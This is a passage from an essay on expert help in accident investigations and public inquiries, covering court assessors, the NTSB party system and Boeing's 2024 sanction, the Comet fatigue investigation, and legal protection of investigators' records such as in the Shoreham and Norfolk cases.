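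Mockett's *The Challenges of Multi-Modal investigation*, slides that seem to date from the mid-2000s, shows eight assessors: three for aviation, three for rail and two for marine accidents. The commission had only nine investigators at the time. Mockett, then the chief investigator, had come from shipping and had to learn the "languages" of aviation and rail.

TAIC also uses outside experts whom it does not call assessors. After an air ambulance helicopter crashed, the aerospace engineer Richard Brown helped it study vortex ring state, an airflow condition that can make a helicopter drop suddenly. The commission found it "virtually certain" that vortex ring state had occurred, according to TAIC's *Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025). Brown has since presented the work at international forums, where other engineers could examine it.

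### Advice that nobody can challenge

An assessor's private advice can settle a technical dispute without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a judge is leading an inquiry into a fire in a block of flats:

1. Two expert witnesses disagree at a public hearing. One thinks a window seal melted within five minutes and let the fire into the wall. The other thinks it would have lasted twenty.
2. The judge can't tell who is right and asks the assessor in private.
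3. The assessor sides with the first expert, because of some laboratory tests on a similar seal.
4. The judge accepts this and writes that the seal probably let the fire in.
5. The manufacturer knows that the seal in those tests was made of a different plastic. It never hears that the tests mattered, so it never points this out.

A warning letter may not help. It must set out the evidence for a criticism, but the judge could properly cite the first expert's testimony without mentioning the assessor. A court reviewing the finding would probably look for some evidence behind it, see the same testimony and let the finding stand. The assessor may have decided the most important question in the inquiry, and the report would present the answer as the judge's own.

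Specialists can get the cause of an accident wrong. In September 2010 a plane carrying skydivers crashed at Fox Glacier, New Zealand, killing all nine people aboard. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) concluded in 2012 that the plane's weight and balance had caused the crash. In October 2015 it said that neither was likely to have been the primary cause (RNZ, 2015). Because TAIC had published its report, outsiders could dispute the technical explanation, and two independent investigators went to dig at the crash site in 2014. The commission's *Process Review into the conduct of the Fox Glacier Inquiry* (2015) lists greater use of external experts among its improvements, including conferences where they can discuss the evidence.

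### *The Bow Spring*

Until *The Bow Spring* (2004), a case about a collision at sea, an English Admiralty judge did not have to show the parties' lawyers the questions put to the assessors or let them respond to the answers. The Court of Appeal held that this was incompatible with the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers on both sides must see the assessors' advice and have a chance to argue that the judge should not follow it. If the lawyers in that case had seen the advice, they might have cleared up a point central to the dispute.

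Mr Justice Gross turned the ruling into a procedure the following year, in a case about two ships that collided on the Orinoco River in Venezuela. The Academy of Experts' *Guidelines for Assessors* describes the procedure. The judge discusses the likely topics with the lawyers no later than closing arguments, and normally keeps to those topics when questioning the assessors. The lawyers then receive the questions and answers before they see a draft judgment, and can respond, usually in writing. If the judge goes back to the assessors after that, the lawyers normally can't comment again, because Gross wanted to avoid the cost and delay of "ping pong" after the hearing.

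This would probably have saved the window-seal manufacturer, provided that the assessor's answer mentioned the tests. Disclosure is only useful if assessors have to give their reasons. If the assessor had simply written "five minutes is more likely", the manufacturer would have had nothing specific to correct and could not have cross-examined the assessor to find out more.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to inquiries. Article 6 protects people when a court decides their legal rights or a criminal charge, and a public inquiry decides neither. The Privy Council's ruling on Mount Erebus may give a better basis for disclosure, because it requires an inquiry to listen to people whom a finding could harm.

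In practice, British inquiries disclose some advice voluntarily. Browning says that core participants will "ordinarily" see what assessors submit. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry promised in its protocol to disclose and publish only formal written advice that the chairman intended to take into account, and it expected assessors to give most of their help informally. The Post Office inquiry, which had assessors for governance and IT, adopted the same wording in *The Assessors*. Under this rule, the fire judge could settle the dispute about the seal using an assessor's informal advice, without disclosing it.

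Some informality between the chair and the assessors is sensible. A chair who had to publish every request to explain a diagram would soon stop asking, and dozens of core participants could spend months commenting on the answers. A better rule would let assessors explain undisputed matters in private, but require any opinion that helps settle a disputed point to go to the participants in writing, with reasons. Outsiders would still have to trust the chair to tell the two kinds of advice apart.

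TAIC gives interested parties another chance to object. According to its *Final report and publication*, it sends them draft reports, and its commissioners sometimes interview a witness again on a contentious point or invite parties to discuss their submissions. A manufacturer could challenge the reasoning in the draft without knowing who had suggested it, which works well if the draft explains the technical argument in full.

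### When every expert has ties to the industry

Disclosing an assessor's advice does not show whether the assessor had a reason to favour one side. The *Inquiries Act 2005* generally stops a minister from appointing a panel member who has a direct interest in the subject or a close association with an interested party. Section 11, which covers assessors, has no such rule. An inquiry can still ask assessors about their interests, but it's odd that the Act is stricter about panel members, who publicly sign the findings, than about assessors, who advise in private.

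Grenfell shows how these ties can come to light. In December 2019 the prime minister named the engineer Benita Mehra as a decision-making member of the inquiry panel, according to the Cabinet Office's *Name of Grenfell Tower Inquiry panel member announced* (2019). Because her name and role were public, bereaved families and survivors could object that an engineering society she had led had received money from the charitable foundation of Arconic, which made the tower's cladding panels. She resigned a month after she was named.

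The assessors had more ordinary ties to government and industry. Montgomery had been a director general in the government department responsible for building regulations, although he worked on neighbourhoods and regeneration. Nethercot had chaired a British Standards committee and worked with steel construction companies. Their biographies mention no work for Kensington and Chelsea, the council that owned the tower. Anyone who understands public housing or structural engineering has probably worked for a council, a ministry or a builder.

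The problem is much worse if a handful of companies employ or fund nearly everyone who understands the technology. Advanced AI may be such a field, since the companies that train the largest models control most access to them. A strict ban on ties to those companies would leave an inquiry with advisers who had never worked on the systems it was investigating. The shipping rules were instead designed to provide assessors who had done the accused officer's job.

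Working in a profession can make an assessor too comfortable with its normal practices. Mersey's court, whose assessors included mariners, found that the *Titanic* had been going too fast. But it did not blame her captain, because other experienced captains also kept up their speed near ice in clear weather. The assessors agreed that the practice was dangerous, but their background may have made them more forgiving of a captain who had followed it. Mersey could also have reached the same view without them.

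Appointing assessors with ties to rival companies would help where the companies' interests conflict, because an engineer from one firm has little reason to protect another firm's design. But if both firms use the same unsafe method, both engineers may prefer a report that calls it standard practice. The inquiry would then also need someone from a neighbouring field, such as a statistician or a specialist in another kind of safety-critical system, to question the method. That person might miss details that an insider would notice.

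An inquiry should treat former employees separately from people who still receive company money. Someone who left years ago may know where to look, but may also have a grudge, shares in the company or a confidentiality agreement. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants has more to lose by criticising it. An inquiry could publish all of these interests. It could also ask assessors to sign the report or give reasons for dissenting, as the shipping rules did.

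If the only person who understands a disputed point has a serious conflict of interest, the inquiry should call that person as an expert witness rather than appoint them as an assessor. The inquiry would still get their technical knowledge, and counsel could question them in public about who had paid for their work.

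## Technical investigators and the companies' own engineers

Everyone else in an inquiry relies on the evidence that investigators gather. A judge or an assessor can question a laboratory result, but usually can't recover a part of the wreck that nobody kept. Investigators in turn rely on the companies involved, because the people who built a machine generally know it best.

### From the accident site to the draft report

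The first job is to preserve evidence. Under the National Transportation Safety Board's regulations, an airline that has an accident must preserve the wreckage and all related records until the board takes custody of them. Rescuers may move wreckage to free the injured or protect the public, but someone should sketch or photograph its original position if possible.

For a major accident, the NTSB sends a "go team" to the scene. The investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each covering one aspect of the accident, such as the engines or air traffic control. An NTSB investigator chairs each group, and many of the other members come from companies, unions and the FAA. They all examine the same wreckage and records, and the investigator-in-charge usually holds a meeting at the end of each day to compare results.

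Investigators also interview witnesses. A witness can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, but the representative can't add to the testimony or advocate for the witness's employer. An investigator can remove a representative who tries to do either.

Every member of a group must sign the group's field notes before leaving the scene. Disagreements about physical evidence, such as the position of a lever, are much easier to settle while the evidence is still there. According to the guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a member who still disagrees signs anyway and writes the objection into the notes.

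Tests on components or in simulators may take months longer. Each group's chair then writes a factual report, which the members can comment on but not veto. NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report, and the board members debate it at a public meeting, where neither the companies nor the families can address the board. If investigators find a danger that needs immediate action, the board can issue an urgent recommendation at any stage.

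### Entry, seizure and compelled answers

NTSB investigators can enter accident sites, seize wreckage and compel testimony. Under Part 831 of the federal regulations, they can also copy medical records, order an autopsy and subpoena personal electronic devices.

The board also has the sole right to decide when and how anyone tests the evidence. This matters because some tests destroy what they examine. If a manufacturer cut open a cracked bolt in its own laboratory, nobody could repeat the examination.

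In the 2022 edition of the regulations, the maximum civil penalty for breaking certain investigation rules was $1,850, which is too small to matter to an aircraft manufacturer. The board depends much less on fines than on the courts and on companies' wish to stay involved.

British air accident investigators have similar powers under Regulation 996/2010, an EU law that Britain kept after Brexit. It entitles them to immediate, unrestricted access to the site and wreckage, and to control of the flight recorders. They can call witnesses and require them to give evidence, and can see relevant records held by the aircraft's owner, operator or manufacturer.

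### How the party system works

The NTSB has a staff of roughly 400 and handles some 2,500 cases a year, about 2,000 of them in aviation, according to its publication *The Party System*. It couldn't employ a specialist in every engine and signalling system, so it borrows specialists from organisations that it names as parties.

A party must have some connection with the accident, but where practicable the people it sends should not have been directly involved. The FAA is automatically a party to aviation investigations. Nobody else has a right to join, and the NTSB's choice of parties is final. The NTSB almost never lets a company send an outside consultant, because it wants people who know the product from working on it.

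Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. Their job is to limit what a client has to pay, which could mean steering investigators away from a damaging fact or collecting evidence for a lawsuit. Each company representative signs a statement that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The statement accepts that the facts may eventually end up in court, and it bars the company from claiming privilege there to withhold information it received through the investigation.

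The company has an advantage over the families because its engineers see the wreckage in the first days, while an engineer the families hire has to wait.

A party's coordinator receives the signed field notes of every group, including those the party did not join. Under the 2022 rules, the party can pass information to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge about a planned improvement before making it. Early access can prevent a second accident. For example, a manufacturer that learns a valve has failed can start checking the same valve on other aircraft long before the board publishes anything.

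In return, parties must hand over everything relevant and say nothing in public without permission. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and provide the results. Boeing and other manufacturers objected to an earlier version of this rule, fearing that they would have to wait for permission before making safety improvements. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) requires only that they disclose the review.

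Parties help only with fact-finding. Engineers from Boeing and the airline can agree that a bolt is broken, but when they discuss why it broke, each has a reason to prefer the explanation that costs their employer less. NTSB staff therefore do the analysis themselves, and the parties give their own explanations in written proposals.

This division between fact-finding and analysis is sensible but incomplete, because somebody has to choose which facts to look for. An engineer who suggests testing a valve before the wiring has already influenced the analysis, perhaps without meaning to. The NTSB's group chair therefore needs enough technical knowledge to ask why the valve should be tested first.

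### The people who know most have most to lose

Salon (1999) reported that Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, had commissioned the RAND Corporation to study the party system because of worries about conflicts of interest. Defenders told the magazine that every party had a conflict, so the rival interests would balance out, but critics disagreed.

Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Safety in the Skies*, the report of that study, that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances "despite inherent conflicts of interest". They thought the conflicts could damage an investigation's integrity, or at least appear to. The danger had grown as lawsuits involved more money and NTSB findings became more important to them. They also found that the agency lacked training, equipment and facilities, which made it harder for its staff to lead the outside experts.

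The NTSB has denied that there is a conflict. When it revised its rules in 2017, an organisation of air crash families asked to take part in investigations, to offset the influence of companies with a strong economic interest in the result. The board refused because it did not consider the families' representatives technical experts. It added that its investigations have no legal consequences and that parties take no part in determining the cause. RAND's view is more convincing, because a manufacturer's interest comes from the lawsuits and lost orders that may follow a report, whatever the report's legal status.

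The investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, shows that investigators can miss research the manufacturer holds. They suspected that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. Boeing told them it had no studies proving or disproving this theory, but it had studied vapour combustion in the centre tank of military 747s, according to an encyclopaedia entry that Akarinohon reproduces. The investigators reached the fuel tank explanation anyway. PlaneSafe, a group representing crash victims' families, complains that NTSB staff have to "ask the right question" to get such information, and it is hard to ask about a study without knowing it exists.

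Rivalry between parties helps when one company has a reason to expose another's mistake, but it can also turn into lobbying. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, lost its tail fin and crashed in New York, killing 265 people. The airline and Airbus disagreed about how much the pilots' training and the design of the rudder controls had contributed.

A former NTSB chair, Ellen Engleman Conners, said that both companies put intense pressure on board members over the wording of the report. She thought this had delayed the investigation without changing its result. But the board, with two members dissenting, reordered the causes its staff had proposed, giving more emphasis to the rudder controls and less to the airline's training. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes an innocent explanation,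 that the new order better matched the board's new recommendations. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether the lobbying worked.

### Boeing breaks the rules

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Boeing became a party to the investigation and signed the agreement two days later. In March the NTSB warned Boeing about protecting investigative information.

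On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice-president for quality, briefed journalists without the NTSB's knowledge. In a letter to Boeing two days later, the NTSB (2024) said she had released non-public information and speculated about the cause. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. Boeing had also described the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the panel, which the board called false.

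The NTSB considered removing Boeing as a party but decided on lesser penalties:

- Boeing lost access to the information the investigation was producing.
- It could not question other participants at the hearing in August.
- The NTSB would subpoena its witnesses.

The board also told the Justice Department, which was already investigating whether Boeing had broken an agreement made after two earlier fatal crashes. Boeing apologised, according to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024).

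Without a ban on talking to journalists, a company can explain an accident first and make its own version the familiar one. If the board later finds something else, it has to correct the public's impression as well as establish the facts. Investigators may also find it harder to get honest answers from factory workers who have just heard that the inquiry's purpose is to find the culprit.

The penalties took away the benefits of being a party, but Boeing still had to provide records and witnesses. The NTSB probably could not comfortably have gone further, because it still needed to know how Boeing built the aircraft. Boeing's part in the investigation did not protect it from criticism. In June 2025 the board cited Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in its statement of probable cause.

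### Other ways to get expert help

Under Annex 13, the international standard, company engineers usually work through a government. If an American-built airliner crashes in Britain, British investigators lead, the United States sends an official called an accredited representative, and the manufacturer's engineers can come as that official's advisers. The NTSB supervises these advisers and holds them to its rules on releasing information. The British investigators still need the manufacturer's knowledge, but the company is not a party in its own right.

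RAND proposed using more people without a stake in the result. It wanted academics and private consultants to join the party process as full participants, and recommended that the NTSB survey federal laboratories and universities for suitable expertise. Flight International reported that RAND called the agency "insular" for neglecting such people. By 2007 the NTSB had a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several defence laboratories, but NASA and the laboratories mostly played a supporting role.

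Independent experts cost money and take time to learn an unfamiliar product. A university metallurgist can explain why a piece of metal cracked, but may not know that the factory had recently changed its drilling method. It is probably best for the manufacturer to explain its product and for someone else to run the decisive tests. Britain did roughly this in 1954, when the world's first jet airliner began breaking up in the air for unknown reasons.

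### The Comet investigation

The de Havilland Comet entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew so high that passengers needed a pressurised cabin, which stretched slightly on every flight and relaxed again on landing. Repeated loads like this can slowly crack metal that would easily withstand the same load once. Engineers call this fatigue, and de Havilland knew about it. The company had designed the cabin to withstand a higher multiple of its working pressure than any country required, according to the official report, quoted in Bozovic's *Remembering the Comet*.

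On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. It broke up while climbing through 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The Comets stopped flying while engineers modified the parts they thought most likely to have failed. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, another Comet, G-ALYY, left Rome for Cairo, broke up on its way to 35,000 feet and fell into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 aboard. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes both losses.

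The modifications were a reasonable attempt to address every cause anyone could think of, but they missed the real one. The fleet stopped flying again, and the government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state laboratory under Sir Arnold Hall.

Hall's team had two sources of evidence. The first was the wreck off Elba, which lay in fairly shallow water. Salvage crews searched for it with underwater television cameras and had recovered about 70% of it by the end of August. Investigators at Farnborough fitted the pieces onto a wooden frame in the shape of the aircraft, as Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* recounts. They could not salvage the Naples wreck.

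The second was G-ALYU, a Comet that had not crashed, which BOAC provided. Engineers built a steel water tank around its fuselage, with the wings sticking out through seals in the sides. The tank was 112 feet long, 20 feet wide and 16 feet high, and held 200,000 gallons, according to a newsreel information sheet from Learning on Screen.

Each simulated flight took about five minutes and stood for a real flight of three hours:

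1. Pumps forced extra water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of cruising flight.
2. Hydraulic jacks bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts.
3. The engineers released the pressure and began again.

The engineers filled the cabin with water because water hardly compresses. When the cabin failed, it only split, and they could see where. Compressed air would have made it explode, destroying the evidence and endangering the staff.

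G-ALYU's cabin split on 24 June 1954. The aircraft had made 1,221 flights before the test and 1,836 simulated flights in the tank. The total of 3,057 was equivalent to about 9,000 hours of flying. The skin had torn from a bolt hole near an escape hatch.

This proved that fatigue could burst a Comet's cabin, but not that it had burst the one off Elba. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. At the public inquiry, Percy Walker, who ran Farnborough's structures department, agreed under questioning that the test cabin had lasted the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. But given all the known failures, he expected the cabins' flying life to be "very short indeed", according to Papers Past's *Comet Inquiry*. Fatigue life varies a good deal between almost identical structures, so the test cabin's longer life did not rule out earlier fatigue failures in the two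 lost aircraft.

The salvaged wreckage supplied the missing evidence when a section of G-ALYP's roof was found to have fatigue cracks around the openings for its direction-finding equipment. The Science Museum now holds the section in its collection, under the title *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

De Havilland's own fatigue test had suggested a much longer life. The company had first put the test section under unusually high pressure to check its strength, which probably made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than in a normal Comet. The engineers who knew the aircraft best had made an honest mistake, and it was revealed only by a test on a complete aircraft from the fleet.

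### Lord Cohen's inquiry

On 8 September 1954 the Lord Chancellor appointed Lord Cohen, a senior judge, to hold a public inquiry with three assessors, Sir William Farren, Professor Duncan and Air Commodore Wheeler (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955)). The tank tests had produced their main result before hearings began in October, so the Crown's lawyer, Sir Lionel Heald, opened by telling the court that fatigue had destroyed the Comets.

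The hearing looked much like a trial. De Havilland hired Sir Hartley Shawcross, a former attorney general, who cross-examined Hall, the head of the laboratory that had found the fault. Hall said that the tests had revealed no inherent defect in the design and that the aircraft needed only slight changes, including a thicker skin, according to Papers Past's *"Slight" Changes Needed*. His testimony was very useful to the company.

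Cohen reported on 1 February 1955. The minister told Parliament that structural failure of the pressure cabin, "brought about by fatigue", had caused the Elba accident (Hansard, 1955). Cohen could not give a definite cause for the Naples accident without the wreckage, but he found nothing inconsistent with the same explanation.

The attorney general had also asked whether the accident was due to anyone's wrongful act, default or negligence, and Cohen answered that it was not. The NTSB's rules would keep it from answering such a question today, and the investigators did not need the answer to discover that the cabin was too weak. But by answering it, Cohen, a judge, publicly cleared de Havilland of negligence, which a modern no-blame report can't do. The company still lost its lead. By the time a much-improved Comet was ready four years later, Boeing and Douglas were taking over the market.

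The Comet investigation is a good model for investigating a new technology because Farnborough could test an undamaged aircraft to destruction and check the result against the wreckage. It therefore did not have to choose between the manufacturer's theory and its own guesses. It also had engineers good enough to design the experiment, and a government can't hire such engineers in a hurry after an accident.

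### Keeping investigators apart from the regulator

The Air Registration Board, which was responsible for checking that British aircraft were airworthy, sent its own lawyer to Cohen's inquiry. It had reason to be represented, because explaining why a certified aircraft broke up partly involves asking whether it should have been certified. A regulator that investigates such an accident has to judge whether its own rules were too weak, and its staff may have approved the part that failed.

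Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for this reason. The NTSB has no authority to regulate, fund or operate transport. When it named the FAA first in the probable cause of the Washington midair collision, it was criticising an agency whose decisions it had played no part in. America's nuclear regulator, by contrast, investigates events to which its own oversight may have contributed. *Planes, Trains & Automobiles*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, argues that this recreates the conflict Congress removed from transport. Britain's arrangement is in between, since its air accident investigators are independent but belong to the transport department.

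The drawback of separation is that the investigator can't act on a danger itself. The NTSB can only recommend grounding a fleet, while the FAA can order it immediately. The two agencies therefore have to share information quickly. The FAA takes part in the fact-finding as a party and has to pass on what it learns, but it has no say in determining the probable cause.

Investigators also have to discuss what is practical. In 2004 the NTSB was promoting a scheme called "Safety With A Team", under which it worked more closely with transport agencies when drafting recommendations, so that the agencies would be more likely to carry them out. Critics thought this might lead the NTSB to avoid recommending anything difficult. If an investigating agency recommends only what the regulator already wants to do, its recommendations will usually be accepted, but there is little reason to keep it separate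 from the regulator.

The separation is weakest in small accidents. Because the NTSB has 2,000 aviation cases a year, it leaves some of the fact-finding to FAA staff. Under NTSB rules, these remain NTSB investigations and the NTSB alone determines the cause. But if a badly written FAA rule contributed to a light aircraft crash, the person collecting the evidence may work for the FAA.

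## Protecting testimony and records from later use

Some facts investigators need exist only in people's memories. A mechanic may be the only person who knows that he skipped a check, and he may keep quiet if his employer, the police or a bereaved family's lawyer could use what he says against him. Many countries therefore restrict how some of the testimony and records that investigators collect can be published or used in court.

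### Does protection make people more open?

The argument for protection has five steps:

1. People involved in an accident fear that someone will use their words against them.
2. Legal protection reduces that fear.
3. People who are less afraid tell investigators more.
4. Fuller accounts lead to better findings.
5. Better findings prevent accidents.

Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that almost 40% of respondents to the NHS Staff Survey say they would not feel safe raising a concern. This is some evidence of fear, but the figure covers raising concerns in general, so it probably includes many people who worry about an angry manager rather than a lawsuit.

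The evidence that protection reduces the fear comes mostly from professional bodies. When Parliament was considering a protected system for health investigations, the British Medical Association said doctors must be able to report errors "without the fear of these reflections being used against them". An MP quoted this in a committee debate (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026). The association represents people who would benefit from protection, but the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, also supported the idea.

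It is harder to establish that protection makes people disclose more, and courts have mostly had to rely on their own judgement. In 2010 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an order to disclose a cockpit recording in a damages case, noting that the first judge had seen no evidence of a "chilling effect", meaning that disclosure would make people less open in future. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), an English High Court judge called the chilling effect of disclosing interviews "serious and obvious", without citing any measurements. A proper study would have to compare similar witnesses with and without protection, and find a way to learn what they had withheld.

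Witnesses have reason to fear that their answers to investigators will be used later. In the Tiger Moth case, the court let the dead passenger's family use a report that included the pilot's answers to inspectors.

Better information can improve findings. After the Lockhart River crash, the Australian investigators could not reach a finding about the pilots' teamwork because they had no cockpit voice recording. But the benefit varies a lot between accidents. For example, no witness could have told the Comet investigators about the metal fatigue.

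Better findings prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. The NTSB says recipients adopt most of its recommendations. But according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), an official review by Penny Dash found in 2025 that investigations in English healthcare produced many recommendations "without resulting in tangible improvements".

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that protection reduces fear and that people then say more, both of which rest mainly on practitioners' belief. These claims are plausible enough to justify protecting interviews, because a witness can choose how much to say, but they are less convincing as a reason to protect automatic recordings.

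### What the law protects

Annex 13, the international air accident standard, lists the records that a state should normally use only for investigating accidents. In the 2010 edition, which the High Court quoted, they were:

- statements that investigators take from people
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about the people involved
- cockpit voice and image recordings, and their transcripts
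- recordings from air traffic control, and their transcripts
- opinions that investigators express in their analysis

A state can release these records for another purpose only if a suitable judicial authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this investigation or future ones, at home and abroad. In England and Wales, the High Court makes that decision. Investigators can include parts of the records in their final report if they need them for the analysis. This does not determine whether a claimant can use the report in court.

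The annex protects the records but not the facts in them, so police who can't read a pilot's interview with investigators can still question the pilot. Because of the balancing test, an investigator can't honestly promise a witness that nobody else will ever see the interview, only that a judge is unlikely to allow its disclosure.

American law is stricter about cockpit recordings. The US Code forbids the NTSB to release any part of them, although the board does publish written transcripts. According to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, the ban goes back to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141. Shortly before take-off, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that the recorder would pick it up "in case we crash". They then failed to set the wing flaps and slats properly, and the plane crashed. Congress passed the ban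 after the release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline.

That history suggests Congress was at least as concerned about privacy as about candour. Under a separate section of the US Code, people suing over a crash can still obtain a recording, but only if a judge reviews it in private, decides that they need it for a fair trial, and issues an order limiting its use.

British public inquiries can't rely on secrecy in the same way, because they normally question witnesses in public. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a witness can refuse to answer a question if the answer might be incriminating, just as in a civil court. The Attorney General can overcome such a refusal by giving an undertaking, a formal promise that prosecutors will not use a witness's answers against that witness. Individuals who testified at the Grenfell Tower Inquiry received one in 2020. Prosecutors can still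 use evidence they obtain elsewhere, and can charge a witness who lies to the inquiry. An undertaking also doesn't protect a witness's job or reputation, since the employer can watch the hearing.

### England's "safe space" for health investigations

In 2017 the government set up an investigation branch for the NHS, modelled on accident investigators in other industries. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced it in 2023. HSSIB investigates patient safety incidents in NHS and private healthcare in England and can enter premises and demand documents.

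The "safe space" at the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is a legal ban on the unauthorised disclosure of protected material from its investigations. For example, a nurse could tell HSSIB that she gave the wrong dose because two drugs had nearly identical labels. Investigators could use her account to recommend new labels, but normally couldn't pass it to her employer. HSSIB also has no power to penalise NHS bodies, as Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) explains.

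HSSIB nearly lost its independence in 2026. The Dash review had recommended moving its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health providers and can prosecute them. In May the government included the move in its Health Bill. The government promised to keep the safe space, with an "internal wall" between the CQC's investigators and its regulatory staff.

The ban on disclosure would have stayed, so the dispute was largely about whether people would still trust it. Patient safety managers doubted that staff would trust it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). HSSIB's interim chief executive told MPs that, as part of the CQC, HSSIB would find it very difficult to comment on the regulator's work.

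The CQC itself warned that its investigators would hold information its regulatory staff did not know about, which could create a risk to patients "on which we cannot take action", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), it also described a case in which its regulatory staff would ask a court to admit a report as evidence and its investigators would oppose them.

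Ministers dropped the plan in October. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its account of the bill to include "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". HSSIB therefore remains separate from the regulator. The bill had passed from the Commons to the Lords by mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

The CQC's warning applies to any safe space, even one in a separate body. A regulator that cannot see the protected testimony may not know about a danger that investigators have already heard about. Investigators can reduce this risk by making the danger public quickly without identifying the witness, but that is difficult in a small hospital department where everyone knows who was on duty.

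### The Shoreham air show

On 22 August 2015, a roughly 60-year-old Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto the A27 road during a display at the Shoreham air show in West Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived with injuries.

Sussex Police and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated separately. The police took about 330 statements but also wanted the AAIB's interviews with Hill, film from two cockpit cameras, and the results of tests done after the crash. The AAIB's *Shoreham High Court Judgment* notes that the transport secretary left the decision to the court, although his lawyer explained the risks to future investigations. The British Airline Pilots Association opposed disclosure.

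The application appeared to be the first of its kind in England and Wales, so the judges had to devise a procedure. They heard the general arguments in public, then excluded the public and the pilots' association while they discussed facts that might prejudice a criminal trial. For the last part, they excluded the police's lawyers as well.

In September 2016 the High Court made three decisions:

| What the police wanted | Decision | Main reason |
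|---|---|---|
| Hill's interviews with the AAIB | Refused | Disclosure would discourage candour and be unfair to Hill |
| Film from the cockpit cameras | Granted | It recorded the flight itself, and disclosure was unlikely to stop pilots installing cameras |
| Reports of test flights and of the aircraft's mechanical condition | Refused | Given in a confidential annex |

Mr Justice Singh thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order the disclosure of statements made to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Besides the chilling effect on witnesses, he pointed out that the AAIB can compel people to answer, and he saw no clear practice of cautioning them first. Police have to caution a suspect, but if they could collect the AAIB's interviews afterwards, they could get compelled answers without giving the suspect the usual safeguards. This fairness argument applies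 even if disclosure wouldn't make witnesses less open.

A witness for the pilots' association said that disclosing the film might make pilots less willing to carry cameras. Singh was not persuaded, because these cameras had been installed voluntarily for leisure and private commercial reasons, apparently so that the film could be part of a broadcast. Pilots would still have those reasons after the ruling. He distinguished such film from cockpit voice and flight data recordings, which the law normally requires operators to make.

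The police had already withdrawn their requests for speed calculations and a laboratory report. The judge approved, because the police could investigate these matters themselves and the AAIB was going to publish the relevant reports with the names removed. He also required the police to show the film only to their experts, prosecutors, and any defendants and their lawyers, and to return it after any criminal case.

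Hill was later tried for manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

### The Norfolk coroner

The same two judges decided a case about a helicopter crash that killed four men in Norfolk in March 2014. The AAIB reported on the crash in October 2015. In the weeks before the January 2016 inquests, the coroner ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit recording or a transcript. When it did not, she twice fined its chief inspector £100, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*.

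The coroner argued that the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which lets coroners demand documents, had overridden the protection for cockpit recordings. She had a duty to investigate violent or unnatural deaths, and a recording could be important to an inquest, for instance by suggesting that a pilot had suffered a heart attack or committed suicide.

The court ruled that the coroner had no power to demand the recording. The 2009 Act gave coroners general powers, but the judges did not think Parliament had meant these to override the specific rules on air accidents. Only the High Court could order disclosure, after weighing the public interests on each side.

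The judges also objected to the coroner investigating the cause again. A coroner should treat the AAIB's findings as the evidence about the cause unless there is credible evidence that its investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Duplication in inquests* (2016). An inspector can give short additional testimony if necessary.

This avoids paying two bodies to do the same work, one of them without expertise in aviation. But it can make it hard for a family to reopen the question of cause. They need evidence that the investigation went wrong, and the best evidence may be on a recording they can't hear. They can ask the High Court for the recording, but it is harder to make a persuasive application without knowing what is on it.

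### The rebuilt cockpit audio of May 2026

The NTSB's investigation of the UPS Flight 2976 crash exposed a practical weakness in the American ban. On the cockpit recording, investigators heard a "high pitch ringing sound" that began just after the plane rotated for take-off. They tried to identify it using spectrograms, pictures showing how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment, but couldn't. The NTSB published the spectrograms in the investigation's public docket.

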